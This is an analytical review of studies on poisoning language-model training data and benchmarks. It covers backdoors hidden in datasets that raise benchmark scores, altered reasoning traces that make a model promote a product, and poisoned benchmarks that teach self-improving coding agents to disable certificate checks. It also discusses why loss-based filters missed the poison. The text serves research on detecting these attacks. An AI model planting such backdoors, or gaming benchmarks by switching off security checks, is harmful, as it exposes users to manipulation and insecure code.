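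Training on leaked test questions raised scores surprisingly far even when the questions had been rewritten. On MMLU, training on rewritten test questions raised the score by 35 to 40 points, while training on 20,000 separate practice questions raised it by only 2 to 4, so most of the difference must come from the leaked questions. Filtering out close matches reduced the gain by less than a point.

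In the last row, the developer did nothing wrong, but both models scored at least 99.18 percent on MMLU and TweetEval. The adversary had planted a cue that indicated the correct answer in both the training and the test set. The models learned to follow this cue, which would be useless elsewhere. On FalseReject, where the cue couldn't indicate an answer, Qwen scored 86 and Gemma scored 78.

The backdoor also contributed to some of the gains. Some answers in a poisoned test set are the adversary's, so a model that has learned the backdoor scores higher on it. This can account for at most 5 points on MMLU and 10 on TweetEval, because 5% and 10% of the examples were poisoned. On FalseReject, the backdoor lowers the score because it causes refusals, which count against the model. Wu and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why the FalseReject gains were larger when the test set was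 clean.

### Would clean data have done just as well?

For MMLU and TweetEval, the baseline was the original model without any further fine-tuning. A gain over that baseline combines two effects:

$$\underbrace{\text{Score}(M_{\text{clean}})-\text{Score}(M_{\text{base}})}_{\text{effect of fine-tuning on clean data}}\;+\;\underbrace{\text{Score}(M_{\text{FT}})-\text{Score}(M_{\text{clean}})}_{\text{effect of the poison}}$$

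where $M_{\text{clean}}$ is a model fine-tuned on the same dataset without the poison. Wu and colleagues report the sum. For TweetEval, 9,000 of the 10,000 training examples were ordinary tweets with correct labels, from the same collection as the test. It would be surprising if they hadn't helped a model that started at 52 or 56 percent.

The FalseReject comparison is fairer in one respect, because the baseline model was also fine-tuned, and on the same number of examples. But the baseline's examples were all general instructions, while the poisoned dataset replaced 1,300 of them with requests on sensitive topics, 1,034 of which came with helpful answers. Those answers are the obvious reason for the gain.

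Wu and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned examples for the Qwen model. Their discussion doesn't mention a run on entirely clean data, but the gain on the untouched test set shrank on all three tasks as the share of poison increased. The second term in the sum is therefore probably negative, which would mean that the poison made the dataset slightly worse.

The attack can still work, because a developer who compares the new model only with the old one will see an improvement, and has no clean copy of the dataset to try instead. But the results are weak evidence for accuracy-increasing poisoning in the strict sense, in which the altered examples themselves raise accuracy, because BenchDoor hides poison in a dataset that is useful for other reasons.

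### How reliable are the figures?

Wu and colleagues ran each configuration once, so they can't say how much the results vary between random seeds. That variation hardly matters for a gain of 20 points, but it does for the smallest. Qwen's gain of 2.28 points on MMLU is about 2.4 times the standard error from the choice of 5,000 test questions, and variation between training runs would add to the uncertainty.

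The attack success rates depend on the amount of poison, which Wu and colleagues chose after seeing how different amounts worked on Qwen. On TweetEval, 100 poisoned examples in a separate training set were enough for a success rate of at least 99 percent. In the three scenarios where the developer trained on the test set or on examples derived from it, the rate stayed below 8 percent even when the poison made up twice as large a share of the data. It reached 100 percent only at the share used in the main experiments.

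Some of the attacks' success may also come from behavior the models already had. The main results give the attack success rate after training but not before it. On FalseReject, the baseline models scored only 50 to 63, so they may well have refused many requests about self-harm and overdoses without any backdoor. The high benchmark scores are some evidence that the backdoors were selective, because a model that refused everything, or always chose option A, couldn't have improved its score on an untouched test set.

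Preference training, a different method, gave much weaker results. The developer shows the model pairs of answers to the same request and trains it to favour one of them. Wu and colleagues poisoned 10 percent of the pairs, so that the favoured answer expressed a negative view of AI. The attack success rate on new prompts rose from 1 to 30 percent for Pythia-2.8B, while the benchmark score rose by only 1 point. For Qwen2.5-7B, the benchmark score rose by 18.3 points, but attack success reached only 7 percent. After training, both models favoured the adversary's answer in more than 98 percent of the poisoned training pairs, but they seldom wrote such answers themselves.

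The poison may also be easier to find than the headline results suggest. Wu and colleagues tried a filter that flags examples with unusually high loss, and it caught almost none of the poison. After two epochs of training, nearly every poisoned example had a lower loss than nearly every clean one. A filter for unusually low loss would have separated them almost perfectly in this experiment, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that filtering this way may help. The poisoned examples also carry wrong answers, which a careful check of the labels could reveal.

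Wu and colleagues also didn't measure whether developers would adopt the data.

### Poisoned reasoning data with correct answers

Chaudhari and colleagues made a similar argument in January 2026, nine months before BenchDoor. Their adversary downloads a dataset of worked solutions, alters the reasoning in a few of them and publishes the result. The questions and final answers stay the same, so checking the answers won't reveal the change. The altered reasoning is meant to change how a model trained on the dataset responds to questions on a topic that doesn't appear in the training data.

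In their main experiments, they altered the solutions to 10 chemistry problems in s1K, a small reasoning dataset of 1,000 problems, and trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the altered dataset.

| What the adversary wanted | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Recommend a fictitious chemistry textbook | 79% |
| Give a false account of a chemical concept | 43% |
| Recommend a particular VPN, a privacy service | 69% |
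| Exaggerate how much anonymity a VPN provides | 22% |

The first two results are averages over three training runs. The model never recommended the textbook in answers on unrelated topics. In a separate programming experiment, 200 altered examples out of 20,000 led the model to import the wrong software library in 98 percent of relevant answers. It seems easier to change what a model recommends than the facts it states about a subject, perhaps because its earlier training data contains plenty of correct information that counteracts the poison.

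Benchmark scores rose at the same time. With the VPN advertisement in the data, accuracy rose from 78.0 to 88.2 percent on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and from 39.4 to 51.0 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On AIME24, a mathematics competition with only 30 problems, it rose from 20.0 to 33.3 percent, or from six problems solved to ten. Chaudhari and colleagues describe the gains as 10 to 15 percent throughout, but when the poison exaggerated the anonymity of VPNs, GPQA accuracy rose only 6.1 points, to 45.5 percent. The two datasets differed in only 10 of 1,000 examples, so the 5.5-point gap between the resulting models is probably mostly noise.

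These gains too are relative to a model that hadn't trained on any version of the dataset. But Chaudhari and colleagues also trained models with different amounts of poison. Attack success rose from zero with clean data to over 80 percent when 2 percent of the examples were poisoned, while the benchmark scores stayed about the same. So the improvement came from the clean solutions, and the poison had no noticeable effect on it. BenchDoor's poison seems to have lowered scores more, possibly because it included wrong answers and made up a larger share of the data.

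A developer's reason to adopt the data also depends on the size of the model. After training on the same dataset, models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters scored lower on the benchmarks than before, so a developer using one of them would have had good reason to reject the data. Models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters improved, and they were also more susceptible to the attack.

### Poisoned benchmarks for coding agents

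A benchmark can influence a system even if nobody trains a model on it. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, studied coding agents that improve themselves. Each agent combines a fixed language model with instructions and software tools. It attempts the tasks in a benchmark, looks at what went wrong, and rewrites its instructions or tools to do better. Since the model's parameters don't change, this is data poisoning only in a loose sense. Kohno also co-wrote the BenchDoor paper, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

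Roesner and Kohno's main benchmark had five tasks that involved fetching data over a secure web connection. The test servers had certificates that a normal security check would reject, so the agent could pass only by switching the check off. That can be reasonable on a private test server, but on the open internet it lets an attacker intercept the connection. They wanted to know whether the agent would keep switching the check off after the benchmark was gone.

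The experiments used three published systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and Hyperagents, with several language models. After a few rounds of self-improvement, each agent solved ten new tasks three times. None of the tasks required anything unsafe. The table adds up the results of repeated runs.

| Agent and language model | Unsafe solutions after the poisoned benchmark | After a clean version |
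|---|---|---|
| DGM (modified), Qwen3.5-397B | 60 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| DGM (modified), gpt-oss-120b | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| DGM (modified), Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 60 | Not reported |
| SICA, Qwen3.5-397B | 60 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| SICA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 | Not reported |
| Hyperagents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

This experiment is better controlled than BenchDoor because it includes a comparison with a clean benchmark, which leaves little doubt that the poison caused the unsafe code. But unlike in BenchDoor, the higher score isn't a benefit separate from the unsafe behavior. The agent scored higher on the poisoned tasks because it had learned to switch off the security check, and nothing suggests that it had become better at programming in general. With Qwen3.5 or Hyperagents, agents that improved themselves on the clean benchmark also reached a perfect score, without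 learning anything unsafe.

The attack was also less dependable than it looks from the table. Roesner and Kohno had to change one of the DGM's internal prompts, which a real attacker couldn't do. Under the original prompt, the system had to look for general improvements instead of fixes for particular tasks, and in preliminary tests it never produced the kind of tool the attack needed. Several other security flaws were unsuitable or rarely carried over to new tasks. One that did carry over, a failure to check digital signatures, appeared in 43, 15 and 35 of 48 solutions in the three systems. All the tasks in each poisoned benchmark served the attack, and Roesner and Kohno leave open whether a few poisoned tasks in a large, ordinary benchmark would have any effect.

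They argue that general improvement conflicts with poisoning, because an adversary wants the agent to learn something specific from the benchmark and apply it where it doesn't belong. The DGM's original prompt fits this argument, since an instruction intended to prevent overfitting also hindered the attack. However, they didn't vary the systems and the language models separately, so other differences could have contributed. The argument also doesn't apply to every kind of poisoning. Chaudhari and colleagues' model improved on three benchmarks unrelated to the attack and still recommended the adversary's products.

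In both studies, later improvement on clean data mostly failed to remove the unwanted behaviour. Chaudhari and colleagues trained a poisoned model for three more epochs on clean reasoning data, and attack success fell only from 81 to 80 percent. Roesner and Kohno let one poisoned agent from each system continue to improve itself on the clean benchmark, and the three agents still wrote unsafe code in 28, 30 and 30 of 30 solutions. Using a general security benchmark, to which Roesner and Kohno had added a task about certificates, made almost no difference. Using a benchmark designed to penalise this flaw reduced the numbers to 8, 0 and 0, but a developer could build such a benchmark only after finding out which flaw the poison had introduced.
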